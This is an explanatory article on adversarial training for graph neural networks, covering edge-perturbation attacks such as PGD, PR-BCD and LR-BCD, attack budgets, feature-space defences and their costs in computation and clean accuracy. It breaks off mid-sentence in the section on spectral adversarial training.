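# Adversarial training for graph neural networks: what it costs in computation and in accuracy on clean data

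## What are graph neural networks, and how can a few changed edges mislead them?

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network that classifies nodes or whole graphs by repeatedly combining each node's features with those of its neighbours. GNNs suit data made of things and the links between them, such as papers and citations, accounts and payments, or atoms and bonds. Every prediction depends on the links, so someone who adds or deletes a few can make the network misclassify a node whose own data is unchanged. Adversarial training is a defence against such tampering. It attacks the network during training and aims to produce a model that classifies correctly on both altered and intact graphs.

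In a citation network, the usual example, each node is a paper, and an edge joins two papers when one cites the other. Each paper has a list of features, typically a row of zeros and ones recording which words from a fixed vocabulary it contains. The adjacency matrix A records the edges in an n-by-n table for n papers, with a 1 in row u and column v if papers u and v share an edge and a 0 otherwise. Most of this research ignores the direction of a citation, so every edge fills two entries, (u, v) and (v, u).

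The task, node classification, is to predict the subjects of some papers given the subjects of the others. Very few papers may be labelled. In *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, Kipf and Welling (2016) trained on 20 labelled papers per subject, which on the citation network Cora is 140 of 2,708 papers.

Edges help because papers mostly cite papers on their own subject. This tendency is called homophily, and *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (Bahi, 2026) measures it as the share of edges that join two nodes of the same class. *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (Li, Han and Wu, 2018) compared a two-layer network that ignored the edges with a two-layer graph network that used them. The first reached 55.9% accuracy and the second reached 79.8%. That 24-point gain depends on the citations, which an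 attacker can change.

### One layer, computed by hand

The most widely studied GNN is Kipf and Welling's graph convolutional network (GCN). One layer of it is

H′ = σ( D̃^(−1/2) Ã D̃^(−1/2) H W )

H holds the features going into the layer, one row per node, and H′ holds what comes out. Ã is the adjacency matrix with ones added on the diagonal, so that every node counts as its own neighbour. D̃ is a diagonal matrix giving each node's number of edges plus one. W is a table of weights that training adjusts, and σ is a simple nonlinear function, usually one that replaces negative numbers with zero. For a single node v the formula comes down to a weighted sum over v and its neighbours u:

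h′(v) = σ( Σ h(u) W / √( d̃(u) × d̃(v) ) )

where d̃ is a node's number of edges plus one. A neighbour with few edges of its own therefore gets more weight than a neighbour with many.

Suppose the vocabulary has two words, "gene" and "market", and the two classes are biology and economics. We set W by hand so that "gene" adds to the biology score and "market" to the economics score. Paper P contains both words and has three neighbours, A, B and C, each with three edges in total. An attacker adds one edge, from P to a paper Q that previously had one edge.

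| Paper | "gene" | "market" | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P itself | 1 | 1 | 1/√(4×4) = 0.250 | 1/√(5×5) = 0.200 |
| A | 1 | 0 | 1/√(4×4) = 0.250 | 1/√(4×5) = 0.224 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1/√(4×4) = 0.250 | 1/√(4×5) = 0.224 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1/√(4×4) = 0.250 | 1/√(4×5) = 0.224 |
| Q | 0 | 1 | no edge | 1/√(3×5) = 0.258 |

Before the attack, biology gets 0.250 from each of P, A and B, for a total of 0.750, and economics gets a total of 0.500 from P and C. The softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities, gives biology 56%. After the attack, biology has 0.200 + 0.224 + 0.224 = 0.647 (adding before rounding) and economics has 0.200 + 0.224 + 0.258 = 0.682. The prediction changes to economics, at 51%, even though the text of P is the same.

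If the attacker had picked a paper that already had nine edges instead of Q, its weight would have been 1/√(11×5) = 0.135, economics would have reached only 0.558, and P would still count as biology. The attacker therefore has to search for an edge that changes the prediction. Most GCNs have two layers, so the prediction for P also depends on papers two citations away, and an edge that does not touch P may be enough to change it.

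Trained networks on real graphs are about as fragile as the toy example suggests. In *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) ran seven attacks on nodes that the models had classified correctly, allowing one changed edge per target. On Cora, the strongest attack made a GCN misclassify 32% of the targets, compared with 13% for a simple baseline that picks edges by degree and features, without using gradients. On Squirrel, a network of Wikipedia pages in which linked pages often belong to different classes, 70% of targets were misclassified after one change.

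The targets in that benchmark were chosen to include the best-connected nodes, whose predictions were much harder to change. One reason, from the arithmetic above, is that an extra neighbour has little effect on a node that already has dozens.

### Evasion, poisoning and backdoors

Attacks differ in when the attacker changes the graph. In an evasion attack, the model is trained on a clean graph, and the attacker then alters the graph it makes predictions on. The calculation for paper P was an evasion attack. In a poisoning attack, the attacker alters the training data before the model learns from it. The same edge can do more harm this way. Ngo and colleagues tested Nettack, an early and still strong attack, on three citation networks and four undefended models. With one changed edge per target, it caused 27.8% misclassification on average as an evasion attack and 32.5% as a poisoning attack.

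A backdoor attack is a form of poisoning with a narrower aim. *Cross-Paradigm Graph Backdoor Attacks with Promptable Subgraph Triggers* (2025) describes an attacker who attaches a trigger to a small set of training nodes and labels them all with one chosen class. The trained model then assigns that class to any node with the trigger and classifies other nodes normally, so an ordinary accuracy test will not reveal the tampering.

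Adversarial training is mainly a defence against evasion, where the attack comes after training. Each training step searches for a damaging change to the graph, then adjusts the weights so that the model classifies correctly despite it. *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* (Gosch, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) lists eight earlier works on the method, of which seven deal with evasion alone and one with both evasion and poisoning. Against poisoning, researchers have more often tried to clean the training graph, for instance by deleting edges between papers with dissimilar words. *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks via Graph Subspace Energy Optimization* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2024) makes the same distinction. However, *Contrastive Adversarial Training for Robust Graph Neural Networks under Label Poisoning* (2026) uses adversarial training against poisoning by attackers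 who falsify training labels.

### The graphs that experiments use

Six datasets recur in this literature. Cora, Cora-ML, Citeseer, Pubmed and OGB-arXiv are citation networks, and OGB-arXiv is by far the largest. Squirrel differs from the other five in its low homophily.

| Dataset | Nodes | Edges | Nodes in largest component | Edges in largest component | Features | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
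| Cora | 2,708 | 5,429 | 2,485 | 5,069 | 1,433 | 7 |
| Cora-ML | 2,995 | 8,158 | 2,810 | 7,981 | 2,879 | 7 |
| Citeseer | 3,327 | 4,732 | 2,110 | 3,668 | 3,703 | 6 |
| Pubmed | 19,717 | 44,338 | 19,717 | 44,338 | 500 | 3 |
| Squirrel | 5,201 | 217,073 | – | – | 3,148 | 5 |
| OGB-arXiv | 169,343 | 1,166,243 | – | – | 128 | 40 |

The table takes the full sizes of Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed from Kipf and Welling, those of Squirrel and OGB-arXiv from Ngo and colleagues, and that of Cora-ML from *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2024). Robustness studies often keep only the largest connected component, the biggest piece of the graph in which a path links every node to every other. The sizes of these components come from *Elastic Graph Neural Networks* (2021) and, for Cora-ML, from *GPromptShield* (2026), whose figures agree with those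 in *Graph Adversarial Immunization for Certifiable Robustness* (2023).

Edge counts for the same dataset vary between papers, and not only because some use just the largest connected component. *Elastic Graph Neural Networks* counts 5,278 edges in the full Cora, slightly fewer than Kipf and Welling do. *Poisoning × Evasion* (2023) lists 10,556, twice as many, because it counts both matrix entries for each edge. Gosch and colleagues use a version of Squirrel without its duplicated nodes. To compare percentages of changed edges across papers, a reader needs to know which edge count each percentage is based on.

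### Accuracy and attack budgets

Clean accuracy is the share of test nodes that a model classifies correctly on the unaltered graph. Robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly after a specified attack, with a budget that limits how much the attacker may change. The limit is needed because unlimited changes could turn any graph into any other. A global budget caps the number of changed edges in the whole graph, often as a share ε of the existing edges, while a local budget caps the changes at any one node.

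Gosch and colleagues use Cora-ML to show how large a global budget can be. They report that 5% of the edges corresponds to 798 changes, while the average node has 5.68 edges. The figure of 798 is 5% of the 15,962 matrix entries that the 7,981 edges fill. Each edge fills two entries, so the budget allows 399 citations to be added or deleted, which is the number the paper's own budget formula gives for the whole graph.

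Their argument still holds with half as many changes. Most Cora-ML nodes have fewer than three edges, and replacing both citations of a two-citation paper takes four changes, so 399 changes could give about a hundred such papers entirely new neighbourhoods. It is then no longer obvious that the model is wrong to classify them differently, because a paper that now cites only economics papers may, based on the graph alone, be an economics paper. When Gosch and colleagues attacked a GCN on Cora-ML with global budgets of 10% and 25%, many of the nodes whose predicted class changed had more changed edges than original edges.

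A local budget, which limits the number of edge changes at each node, prevents this. Their limit is half of the node's edges, rounded down, or a quarter on OGB-arXiv. It would have blocked the attack on paper P because, although P has three edges and may take one change, Q has only one edge and may take none.

The budget also depends on which nodes the attacker targets. In their main experiments, Gosch and colleagues set it relative to the edges of the targeted nodes only. These targets are the test set, which is 10% of the graph, or about 281 papers on Cora-ML. An ε of 0.1 therefore allows roughly 80 changed edges, fewer than one for every three targets.

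A few changed edges can do serious damage. An ordinarily trained GCN had a clean accuracy of 82.5% on Cora-ML. At ε = 0.1, its accuracy fell to 57.4% under PR-BCD, an attack that searches random blocks of possible edges and respects only a global budget, and to 59.2% under LR-BCD, a version that also respects local budgets. At ε = 0.25, the figures were 38.0% and 48.5%. Because robust accuracy depends so much on the attack and budget, it means little when reported without them. All four figures come from adaptive attacks, which are designed against the particular model being tested. Edges found by attacking a different model may do less harm and so make a defence look stronger than it is.

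### Whether the test nodes are present during training

In the transductive setting, the test nodes are in the graph during training, but their labels are hidden. In a citation graph, for example, the model is given a test paper's words and citations but not its subject. Kipf and Welling used this setting, and the standard citation datasets were designed for it. In the inductive setting, the test nodes are added to the graph only after training, as a newly published paper would be.

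In their inductive tests, Gosch and colleagues label 20 papers per class for training and 20 per class for validation, which on Cora-ML makes 140 of each. They keep the 281 test papers out of the training graph entirely and leave the remaining 2,250 or so in it without labels. Holding out the test papers matters a good deal for robustness, because a model trained with access to the clean test graph can resist an attack by memorising that graph.

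### Two complaints about adversarial training

The first complaint about adversarial training is that it takes too much computation. Ordinary training updates the weights once per pass over the graph. After a ten-pass warm-up, Gosch and colleagues run 20 attack steps before each weight update, and each step is a gradient update of the perturbation. Even in a small graph like Cora-ML, the largest component has about 3.9 million pairs of nodes, and an attacker could add or remove an edge between any pair. Gosch and colleagues note that an older method that considers every pair at once would need several terabytes of memory on OGB-arXiv.

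The second complaint is that adversarial training makes the model less accurate on graphs nobody has tampered with. Lee and Park (2025), in *Self-supervised Adversarial Purification for Graph Neural Networks*, write that higher robustness "often comes at the expense of significant accuracy loss". They blame the method itself, which requires a single classifier to be both accurate on clean graphs and robust on altered ones. However, Liu and colleagues found that their own variant of adversarial training raised clean accuracy, a result they called surprising.

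## How does adversarial training simulate attacks on a graph's edges?

Adversarial training runs two optimisations against each other: the attack raises the network's error, and the weight updates lower it. Gosch and colleagues write the goal as

min_θ max_{G̃ ∈ B(G)} Σ_{i=1…m} ℓ( f_θ(G̃)_i , y_i )

G is the clean training graph, with its edges and features. B(G) is the set of graphs an attacker could turn it into within the budget, and G̃ is one of them. The network f has weights θ, f_θ(G̃)_i is its prediction for node i on G̃, and y_i is the correct label. The loss ℓ is small for a confident correct prediction and large for a confident wrong one, and it is summed over the m labelled nodes. The inner part finds the graph in B(G) with the highest total loss for the current weights. The outer part finds the weights that make this highest loss as low as possible. With a budget of zero, B(G)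 contains only G, so the formula describes ordinary training.

The maximum is outside the sum, so the attack must use one altered graph for all the nodes. Attacking a set of photographs is simpler because each photograph has its own perturbation and its own budget. In a citation graph, all the papers share one budget, and one new edge can change the predictions for every paper within two citations of it.

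The order of min and max also matters. Here the attacker responds to a trained model, as in an evasion attack. In *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019) also studied the reverse order, in which the attacker alters the graph first and the defender then retrains on it. They point out that an optimal attacker does at least as much damage by moving second as by moving first.

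When only a few nodes are labelled, such as the 140 labelled papers in Cora, an attack on them changes little of the graph. Most studies therefore add self-training. They first train a model normally and use it to predict labels for the unlabelled nodes. The sum then covers all n nodes, using the predicted labels where true ones are missing.

### The training loop

Nobody can solve the objective exactly, so the two optimisations take turns. Gosch and colleagues use this procedure:

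1. For the first ten epochs (passes over the graph), train on the clean graph. This warm-up makes training more stable.
2. In every later epoch, go back to the clean graph and run a 20-step attack on the model as it now stands.
3. Update the weights once to lower the loss on the attacked graph, then discard that graph.
4. Attack the validation nodes in the same way and measure the updated model's loss on them. Save the weights if this loss is the lowest so far.

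Training stops after 200 epochs without improvement, or after 3,000 epochs at most. Each attack has to be new because the weights have changed, and an edge that caused errors ten epochs ago may no longer do so. Step 4 adds a second attack to every epoch. It also makes the procedure select the model that performs best under attack, which may not be the one that performs best on the clean graph.

The attack used during training is much weaker than the one used in the final test, where PR-BCD runs for 400 steps plus another 100 for fine-tuning. Training therefore uses only a rough estimate of the inner maximum, and the model learns to withstand the graphs that a short search can find.

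### Why edges are harder to perturb than pixels

An edge, such as a citation between two papers, is either present or absent, so an attack can only switch it from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. The gradient of the loss describes such jumps poorly. It is more useful for attacking a photograph, where each pixel can be made slightly lighter or darker and the gradient shows which small changes increase the loss most.

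The other difficulty is that an attacker has too many possible combinations of changes to try them all. A graph with n nodes has n(n−1)/2 pairs of nodes, which comes to 3,086,370 in the largest component of Cora. A budget of 5% of its edges allows 253 changes, and the number of ways to choose 253 pairs from three million has more than 1,100 digits.

The attacker must also consider absent edges, because the most damaging change is often to add one. Graph software normally stores only existing edges, which lets it handle large graphs, but it can compute a gradient for an absent edge only if it represents that pair of nodes explicitly. An attack that represents every pair needs memory that grows with n².

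### Projected gradient descent on edges

Xu and colleagues got around the first difficulty by allowing edges to be partly present during the search. Projected gradient descent (PGD) then works much as it does on images.

The attack gives each pair of nodes u and v a number s(u,v), where 0 means "leave this pair alone" and 1 means "flip it". The altered adjacency matrix is

A′(u,v) = A(u,v) + (1 − 2A(u,v)) × s(u,v)

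Setting s = 0.3 creates an edge with a weight of 0.3 between u and v if there is none, or weakens an existing edge to 0.7. Because s can take any value from 0 to 1, the loss changes smoothly with s, and the attack can follow the gradient.

Each attack step has two parts. The first is a gradient step, a = s + η∇L, where L is the loss and η the step size. This usually takes some numbers outside the range from 0 to 1 and pushes their total over the budget Δ. The second part, the projection, replaces a with the nearest permitted point. Xu and colleagues prove that this point has a simple form:

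s(u,v) = a(u,v) − μ, cut off at 0 below and at 1 above

The same number μ applies to every pair. If the cut-off values already total Δ or less, μ is zero. Otherwise μ is the number that brings their total to exactly Δ. No formula gives μ directly, but the total can only fall as μ rises, so bisection can find it by repeatedly halving an interval that contains μ and keeping the half where μ must lie.

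After the last step, the attack must convert the values of s into whole-edge changes. It draws 20 random graphs, flipping each pair with its own probability s. It discards the graphs that exceed the budget and returns the most damaging of the rest.

With 5% of edges changed, this attack raised a graph convolutional network's misclassification rate on Cora from 18.2% to 28.0%. A greedy attack without the relaxation to partial edges raised the same model's rate to 25.2%.

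Xu and colleagues then put PGD inside a training loop. Unlike the procedure of Gosch and colleagues, their pseudo-code starts each attack from the previous perturbation instead of the clean graph. It also skips the random draws and updates the weights on the graph with fractional edges, so the model trains on graphs that no real attacker could produce. Training took 1,000 iterations, compared with 200 for the ordinary model.

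### One attack step on five papers

Suppose a graph has five papers, and each paper's only feature is its count of the word "gene" minus its count of "market". The values are 2 for A, 1 for B, 0 for C, −1 for D and −2 for E. Papers A, B and C are biology, D and E are economics, and the edges are A–B, B–C and D–E. The model adds a paper's value to its neighbours' values and predicts biology if the sum is positive. It leaves out the degree weights of a real graph convolutional network to keep the arithmetic short.

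The scores are 3 for A, 3 for B, 1 for C, −3 for D and −3 for E, so all five predictions are correct. The logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−score)) turns each score into a probability of biology. The model is least confident about C, where it gives the wrong class a probability of 0.269, compared with 0.047 for each of the others. The total cross-entropy loss (minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability, summed over all five) is 0.508.

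For this model, the gradient for a pair is the sum of two terms, one for each paper. Each term is the paper's wrong-class probability multiplied by how far the change would move its score towards the wrong class. Adding C–E would lower C's score by 2. It wouldn't change E's score, because C's value is 0. The gradient for C–E is therefore 0.269 × 2 + 0.047 × 0 = 0.538. The table gives all ten pairs, with a step size of 2 and a budget of one change.

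| Pair | Change | Gradient | After the gradient step | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C–E | add | 0.538 | 1.076 | 0.692 |
| B–C | delete | 0.269 | 0.538 | 0.154 |
| C–D | add | 0.269 | 0.538 | 0.154 |
| A–E | add | 0.190 | 0.379 | 0 |
| A–B | delete | 0.142 | 0.285 | 0 |
| A–D | add | 0.142 | 0.285 | 0 |
| B–E | add | 0.142 | 0.285 | 0 |
| D–E | delete | 0.142 | 0.285 | 0 |
| B–D | add | 0.095 | 0.190 | 0 |
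| A–C | add | −0.538 | −1.076 | 0 |

After the gradient step, the values add up to 3.78 when clipped to between 0 and 1, which is over the budget of 1. Bisection finds μ, the amount to subtract from each value before clipping, so that the total is 1. It starts with the interval from −2.076 to 1.076, and its first five midpoints are −0.500, 0.288, 0.682, 0.485 and 0.386. The exact answer is μ = 0.384. Subtracting it leaves three pairs above zero, all involving C.

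A real attack would repeat this many times before drawing random graphs. If it stopped here, about half of the draws would add the edge C–E and change nothing else, so 20 draws would almost certainly include that graph. The attack would discard about one draw in five because it contained two or more changes.

Adding the edge C–E lowers C's score from 1 to −1, and the model classifies C as economics. The total loss rises by 1.000, from 0.508 to 1.508, which is almost twice the increase of 0.538 estimated from the gradient. The gradient was accurate for a small fraction of an edge but underestimated the effect of adding a whole one.

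The next step is to update the weight by which the model multiplies the neighbours' values. This weight starts at 1, and the learning rate is 0.1. Ordinary training on the clean graph would raise the weight to 1.055, because the neighbours help the model predict every paper's class. On the attacked graph, the same update lowers it to 0.955, because C's neighbours now push its prediction toward the wrong class. Over many updates, adversarial training can make a model rely less on a paper's citations and more on the paper's own text.

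### PR-BCD: searching a random block of pairs

PGD on edges keeps a number for every pair, which is manageable for Cora but not for graphs much larger than Pubmed. Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, started from the fact that the final answer is nearly all zeros, since an attacker with a budget of 400 changes flips at most 400 pairs. Their method, projected randomized block coordinate descent (PR-BCD), holds only a limited block of candidates at any one time:

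1. Draw a random block of b pairs and set their flip probabilities to zero. Ignore all other pairs.
2. Take a gradient step on the pairs in the block.
3. Project as in PGD, so that the expected number of flips stays within the budget.
4. Keep the pairs whose probability is above zero and replace the rest with new random pairs. If more than half of the block is above zero, replace the half with the lowest probabilities.
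5. Repeat from step 2. In the last phase, stop replacing pairs and reduce the step size.
6. Return to the best state found along the way and draw whole edges at random, as in PGD.

*Poisoning × Evasion* describes step 4 as "survival-of-the-fittest": a harmful pair, once found, stays in the block while others come and go.

Gosch and colleagues use blocks of 500,000 node pairs on most graphs, which is about an eighth of all pairs in Cora-ML. On OGB-arXiv, they use three million out of about 14 billion. Even if the attack replaced the whole block at each of its 20 training steps, it would cover only 0.4% of the pairs.

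A small block of node pairs is enough for PR-BCD because harmful pairs are common, so the attack does not need to find the very best ones. On Cora-ML with a budget of 10% of the edges, Geisler and colleagues found that PR-BCD cut a graph convolutional network's accuracy from 82.7% to 64.5%, while PGD on all pairs cut it to 66.2%. Block size made little difference on small graphs but mattered more on large ones, where running the attack for longer partly made up for using a smaller block. Neither method is guaranteed to find the most damaging changes to the graph.

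Geisler and colleagues also changed the loss that the attack maximizes. Cross-entropy is a poor choice when many nodes share a budget, as the five-paper example shows. Once the attack has added C–E, the model gives the wrong class a probability of 0.731 for C but still only 0.047 for each of the other papers. The gradient for a second change would again be largest at C, which the model already misclassifies. On large graphs, Geisler and colleagues often saw cross-entropy rise without accuracy falling.

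Their replacement, the tanh margin, subtracts the correct class's score from the highest score of any wrong class and applies the hyperbolic tangent. The curve is steepest where the two scores are equal and flattens on both sides, so the attack concentrates on nodes that are close to changing class and gives little weight to those already clearly wrong. A stricter loss that ignored every misclassified node worked well for greedy attacks but hardly helped PGD. Geisler and colleagues suggest that nodes just past the boundary lost their share of the budget and went back to being classified correctly. Gosch and colleagues used the tanh margin for both the attack and the weight updates.

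### LR-BCD: a limit at every node

PR-BCD may use its whole budget around a few nodes. If the budget in the five-paper graph were two changes instead of one, the projection would assign C about 1.53 of the two expected changes, although C has only one edge. Gosch and colleagues designed LR-BCD, the locally constrained version, to prevent this. It uses the same random blocks and gradient steps but a different projection.

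Projecting exactly onto a global budget plus a separate budget for each node is a hard problem, so LR-BCD uses a greedy approximation. Gosch and colleagues treat the choice as a knapsack problem, in which each pair of nodes has a value and its probability counts against the global budget and both nodes' budgets. The algorithm goes through the pairs from highest value to lowest, accepts each one that fits within what remains of all three budgets, and deducts its probability from them.

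With a global budget of 2 and a limit of one change per paper, the algorithm goes through the same column of values after the gradient step, starting with C–E. Its value of 1.076, capped at 1, uses up the limits of both C and E, so the algorithm has to skip B–C, C–D, A–E, B–E and D–E. It then accepts A–B and A–D at 0.285 each and B–D at 0.190. The perturbation is now spread over all five papers, with at most one expected change each. Gosch and colleagues use a stricter limit, half of a node's edges rounded down, under which only B could take a change. Since every change counts against the limits of two nodes, the attack could not change any edge in this graph.

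LR-BCD also converts fractional edge changes back to whole ones without random draws. It makes a final greedy pass that counts each pair as a full change, which guarantees a result within every limit. The main extra work is sorting, which takes time proportional to b log b for a block of b pairs.

The choice of attack affects what the model learns. Gosch and colleagues trained GPRGNN, a GNN that learns how much weight to give to neighbours at each distance, on Karate Club, a small social network. When the simulated attack had no local limits, the trained model almost ignored the edges. This made it very hard to fool with false edges but removed the reason for using a GNN. With local limits, the model became robust and still used the graph. They found a related pattern on Citeseer, where training with PR-BCD switched the model from emphasising what neighbours have in common to emphasising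 how they differ, while training with LR-BCD preserved the original emphasis. If the attacker can replace whole neighbourhoods during training, those neighbourhoods carry no information, so the model learns not to rely on them.

### Mixing clean and attacked nodes

Apart from the warm-up, the procedures above update the weights only on attacked graphs. Some methods also train on clean examples. *GraphDefense* (Wang, Liu and Hsieh, 2019) does this while also addressing the shortage of labels. In a citation graph, a test paper may be four citations away from the nearest labelled paper, but a two-layer network uses information from at most two citations away, so attacks around the labelled papers may teach the model nothing about the test paper's neighbourhood. *GraphDefense* therefore uses an ordinary model to guess labels for the whole graph. In each round, it picks one random group of nodes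 to attack and another to leave alone, searches for a perturbation that harms predictions for the first group, and trains on the known labels together with the guessed labels of both groups.

GraphDefense also lets edge weights take any value during training, even a negative one. Wang and colleagues argue that training, unlike a real attack, doesn't have to produce a valid graph, and that the wider range of weights gives the model more to learn from. They compared this with training on whole edges, where each attack adds or deletes the single edge with the largest gradient. When the test attack changed 100 edges in Cora to harm a group of 100 nodes, accuracy was 40.8% without a defence, 49.2% with whole-edge training and 69.2% with GraphDefense. When the attack changed one edge to harm one node, whole-edge training did slightly better, at 55.4% against 54.0%. Training on fractional edges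 therefore seems able to teach a defence against attacks on whole edges, at least on this small graph.

Wang and colleagues also varied the size of the two groups. The table shows accuracy on Cora after the attack.

| | 100 clean nodes | 200 clean nodes | 300 clean nodes | 400 clean nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 attacked nodes | 63.4% | 69.2% | 61.6% | 62.2% |
| 200 attacked nodes | 52.2% | 54.0% | 55.5% | 55.0% |

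They conclude that the ratio of attacked to clean examples matters and that too many attacked examples hurt performance. Their results support the second claim better than the first. The best result, 69.2%, came from 100 attacked and 200 clean nodes, but the same ratio gave only 55.0% with 200 attacked and 400 clean nodes. Doubling the number of attacked nodes lowered the result by 6 to 15 points in every column of the table, whatever the ratio. The table covers one dataset and gives no error margins, so the peak at 200 clean nodes could be due to chance.

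Adversarial training mixes some clean nodes with attacked ones even when it isn't designed to. Lee and Park show that its loss splits into two parts, one for the nodes that edge changes reach and one for the nodes they don't. In a two-layer network, the unreached nodes are those with no altered edge within two hops, and the model processes them exactly as it would in the clean graph. A larger training budget ε leaves fewer nodes unreached, so ε also sets the mixing ratio. This may be why later methods rarely use separate clean and attacked groups.

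### Which of these methods are still in use

PGD on edges and GraphDefense both date from 2019, but PGD has lasted better. Ngo and colleagues included both PGD and PR-BCD among the seven attacks in their 2026 benchmark. With one changed edge per target, PR-BCD caused more misclassification than PGD in a graph convolutional network on Cora and Citeseer, but PGD caused more on Pubmed (34.1% against 29.6%). Only three attacks, including PR-BCD but not PGD, finished within the 120-hour limit on OGB-arXiv. Newer defences also use PGD. Lee and Park describe GOOD-AT, a 2024 method that uses PGD to generate malicious edges and then trains detectors to remove such edges. GOOD-AT ran out of memory on OGB-arXiv.

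PR-BCD and LR-BCD are now the main attacks used in adversarial training. Geisler and colleagues did not use them this way in 2021 because of the extra work during training, but Gosch and colleagues did in 2023. In 2025, Lee and Park followed the 2023 procedure, with both attacks at ε = 0.2, to train models for comparison with their own defence. GraphDefense seems to have dropped out of use. It is missing from Gosch and colleagues' list of earlier adversarial training methods and from the methods that Lee and Park cite.

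Some newer methods replace the step-by-step search with a second network, the generator, which is trained to produce the perturbations. *Unifying Adversarial Perturbation for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) takes this approach and describes gradient-based perturbation during training as time-consuming. In *AdvSynGNN*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to edges. Their generator takes the features of two nodes and outputs a probability of flipping the edge between them, and a third network penalises altered graphs that look unrealistic. The flip probabilities are then applied to the adjacency matrix with the formula Xu and colleagues used in 2019, so the model again trains on edges that are partly present.

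## How do methods that perturb node features or hidden representations work?

Many methods perturb each node's features or its hidden representation (the values that the network's inner layers compute for it) and leave the edges unchanged. Because these values can change by any small amount, such methods avoid most of the difficulties of switching whole edges on and off.

If g is the gradient of the loss for one node's features, a small change r raises the loss by about g · r. Among all changes of length ε or less, the one that raises this estimate most is

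r = ε g / ‖g‖

which is a step of length ε along the gradient. If the limit applies to each feature separately, the best step is ε times the sign of each entry of g. One backward pass, which works back from the loss to its gradients, gives g for every node at once. The attack needs no rounding to whole edges, and each node has its own budget.

In the five-paper graph of the previous section, suppose an attacker may move every paper's value by 0.1. The attacker lowers the values of the biology papers A, B and C and raises those of the economics papers D and E. The gradient gives an estimate of 0.604 for the new total loss, up from 0.508, and the true value is 0.613. The gradient estimate was much less accurate for the added edge C–E, where it was 1.046 and the true loss was 1.508.

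Perturbing features also takes less memory than perturbing edges on large graphs, though not on small ones. Cora has 2,708 × 1,433 = 3.9 million feature values, slightly more than its 3.7 million pairs of nodes. OGB-arXiv has 21.7 million feature values but about 14 billion pairs.

Perturbed features rarely describe anything real. For example, a paper cannot contain 0.1 of a word. Jin and Zhang (2019), in *Latent Adversarial Training of Graph Convolution Networks*, cite the same problem from research on text, where a perturbed word vector no longer corresponds to any word. Most of these methods therefore use perturbations to smooth predictions, so that similar inputs get similar outputs, rather than to imitate a particular attacker.

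### Penalising predictions that change

One way to do this is to keep the ordinary loss on clean data and add a penalty for predictions that change under attack. Feng, He and colleagues (2019), in *Graph Adversarial Training*, penalise a node for diverging from its neighbours. Their method, GraphAT, minimises

Γ + β Σ_i Σ_{j ∈ N(i)} d( f(x_i + r_i), f(x_j) )

Γ is the ordinary training loss, N(i) is the set of neighbours of node i, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The function d, for instance the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far apart two predicted probability distributions are. The perturbation r_i is the change of length at most ε that moves node i's prediction furthest from its neighbours' predictions. GraphAT approximates r_i with the single gradient step above, then updates the weights to bring the predictions back together. This adds one forward and one backward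 pass to each update. To save time, GraphAT compares each node with only one to three randomly chosen neighbours.

The penalty assumes homophily, so it suits citation networks better than it would suit Squirrel.

Deng, Dong and Zhu (2019), in *Batch Virtual Adversarial Training for Graph Convolutional Networks*, compare a node with itself. They start from virtual adversarial training (VAT), an existing method whose penalty is

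KL( p(y | X_u) ‖ p(y | X_u + r_u) )

Here p(y | X_u) is the model's prediction for node u, and X_u holds the features of every node that can influence it. The penalty compares the model's predictions on perturbed and clean features, so it needs no true labels and can cover all 2,708 papers in Cora, not just the 140 labelled ones. *Virtual Adversarial Training on Graph Convolutional Networks in Node Classification* (2019) gives the same reason for using VAT on graphs. The full loss of Deng and colleagues also includes the usual error on labelled nodes and a term that rewards confident predictions.

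Finding r_u takes a small trick. With no perturbation the two predictions are identical, so the divergence is at its minimum and its gradient is zero. VAT gets around this in three steps:

1. Draw a random direction and scale it down to a tiny length (10⁻⁶ in these experiments).
2. Compute the gradient of the divergence at that point.
3. Rescale this gradient to length ε and use it as r_u.

When the perturbation r is small, the divergence is approximately ½ rᵀHr, where H is the matrix of second derivatives at r = 0. The gradient of the divergence is then approximately Hr. Multiplying by H stretches r most along the direction in which the prediction changes fastest, so even one multiplication turns a random vector towards the worst-case direction.

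On a graph, this procedure can produce overlapping perturbations. In a two-layer network, the perturbation for paper u alters the features of every paper within two citations of u. If the method perturbs all papers at once, the overlapping perturbations add up, exceed ε and are no longer the worst case for any one paper. Deng and colleagues propose two versions of batch virtual adversarial training (BVAT) to address this. The sample-based version picks 100 papers at random for each update, and after each pick excludes every paper within four citations, so that no two perturbations overlap. The optimisation-based version keeps all the papers and uses ten gradient steps to search for a joint perturbation R that maximises the average divergence minus a penalty on large perturbations, γ‖R‖².

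On Cora, an epoch took 36 milliseconds with ordinary training, 39 with the sample-based version and 106 with the optimisation-based one. The optimisation-based version adds ten backward and eleven forward passes but took only about three times as long as ordinary training, probably because fixed overheads account for much of each epoch on a graph this small.

### Perturbing the network's inner values

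Jin and Zhang wanted protection against changed edges without having to search for them. They perturb the output H of the first layer, which already mixes each paper's features with those of its neighbours. Their penalty is the largest squared change in the second layer's output that a perturbation ζ can cause:

max_ζ ‖ Â(H + ζ)W₂ − ÂHW₂ ‖² = max_ζ ‖ ÂζW₂ ‖²

Â is the degree-weighted adjacency matrix of a GCN, W₂ holds the second layer's weights, and ζ has length at most ε for each node. An inner loop of gradient steps finds ζ, and one update then lowers the ordinary loss plus γ times the penalty. This training raised the time per epoch on Cora from 0.3 to 0.7 seconds on an eight-core processor.

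H cancels out of the right-hand side, so the penalty depends only on the graph and W₂, not on the papers' words or labels. In effect, latent adversarial training (LAT) limits the size of the second layer's weights, with the graph determining how that size is measured. LAT is therefore a much weaker substitute for an edge attack than readers might expect from its name.

Li, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Spectral Adversarial Training for Robust Graph Neural Network*, get closer to the edges by perturbing a compressed version of the graph. Spectral adversarial training (SAT) first approximates Â by

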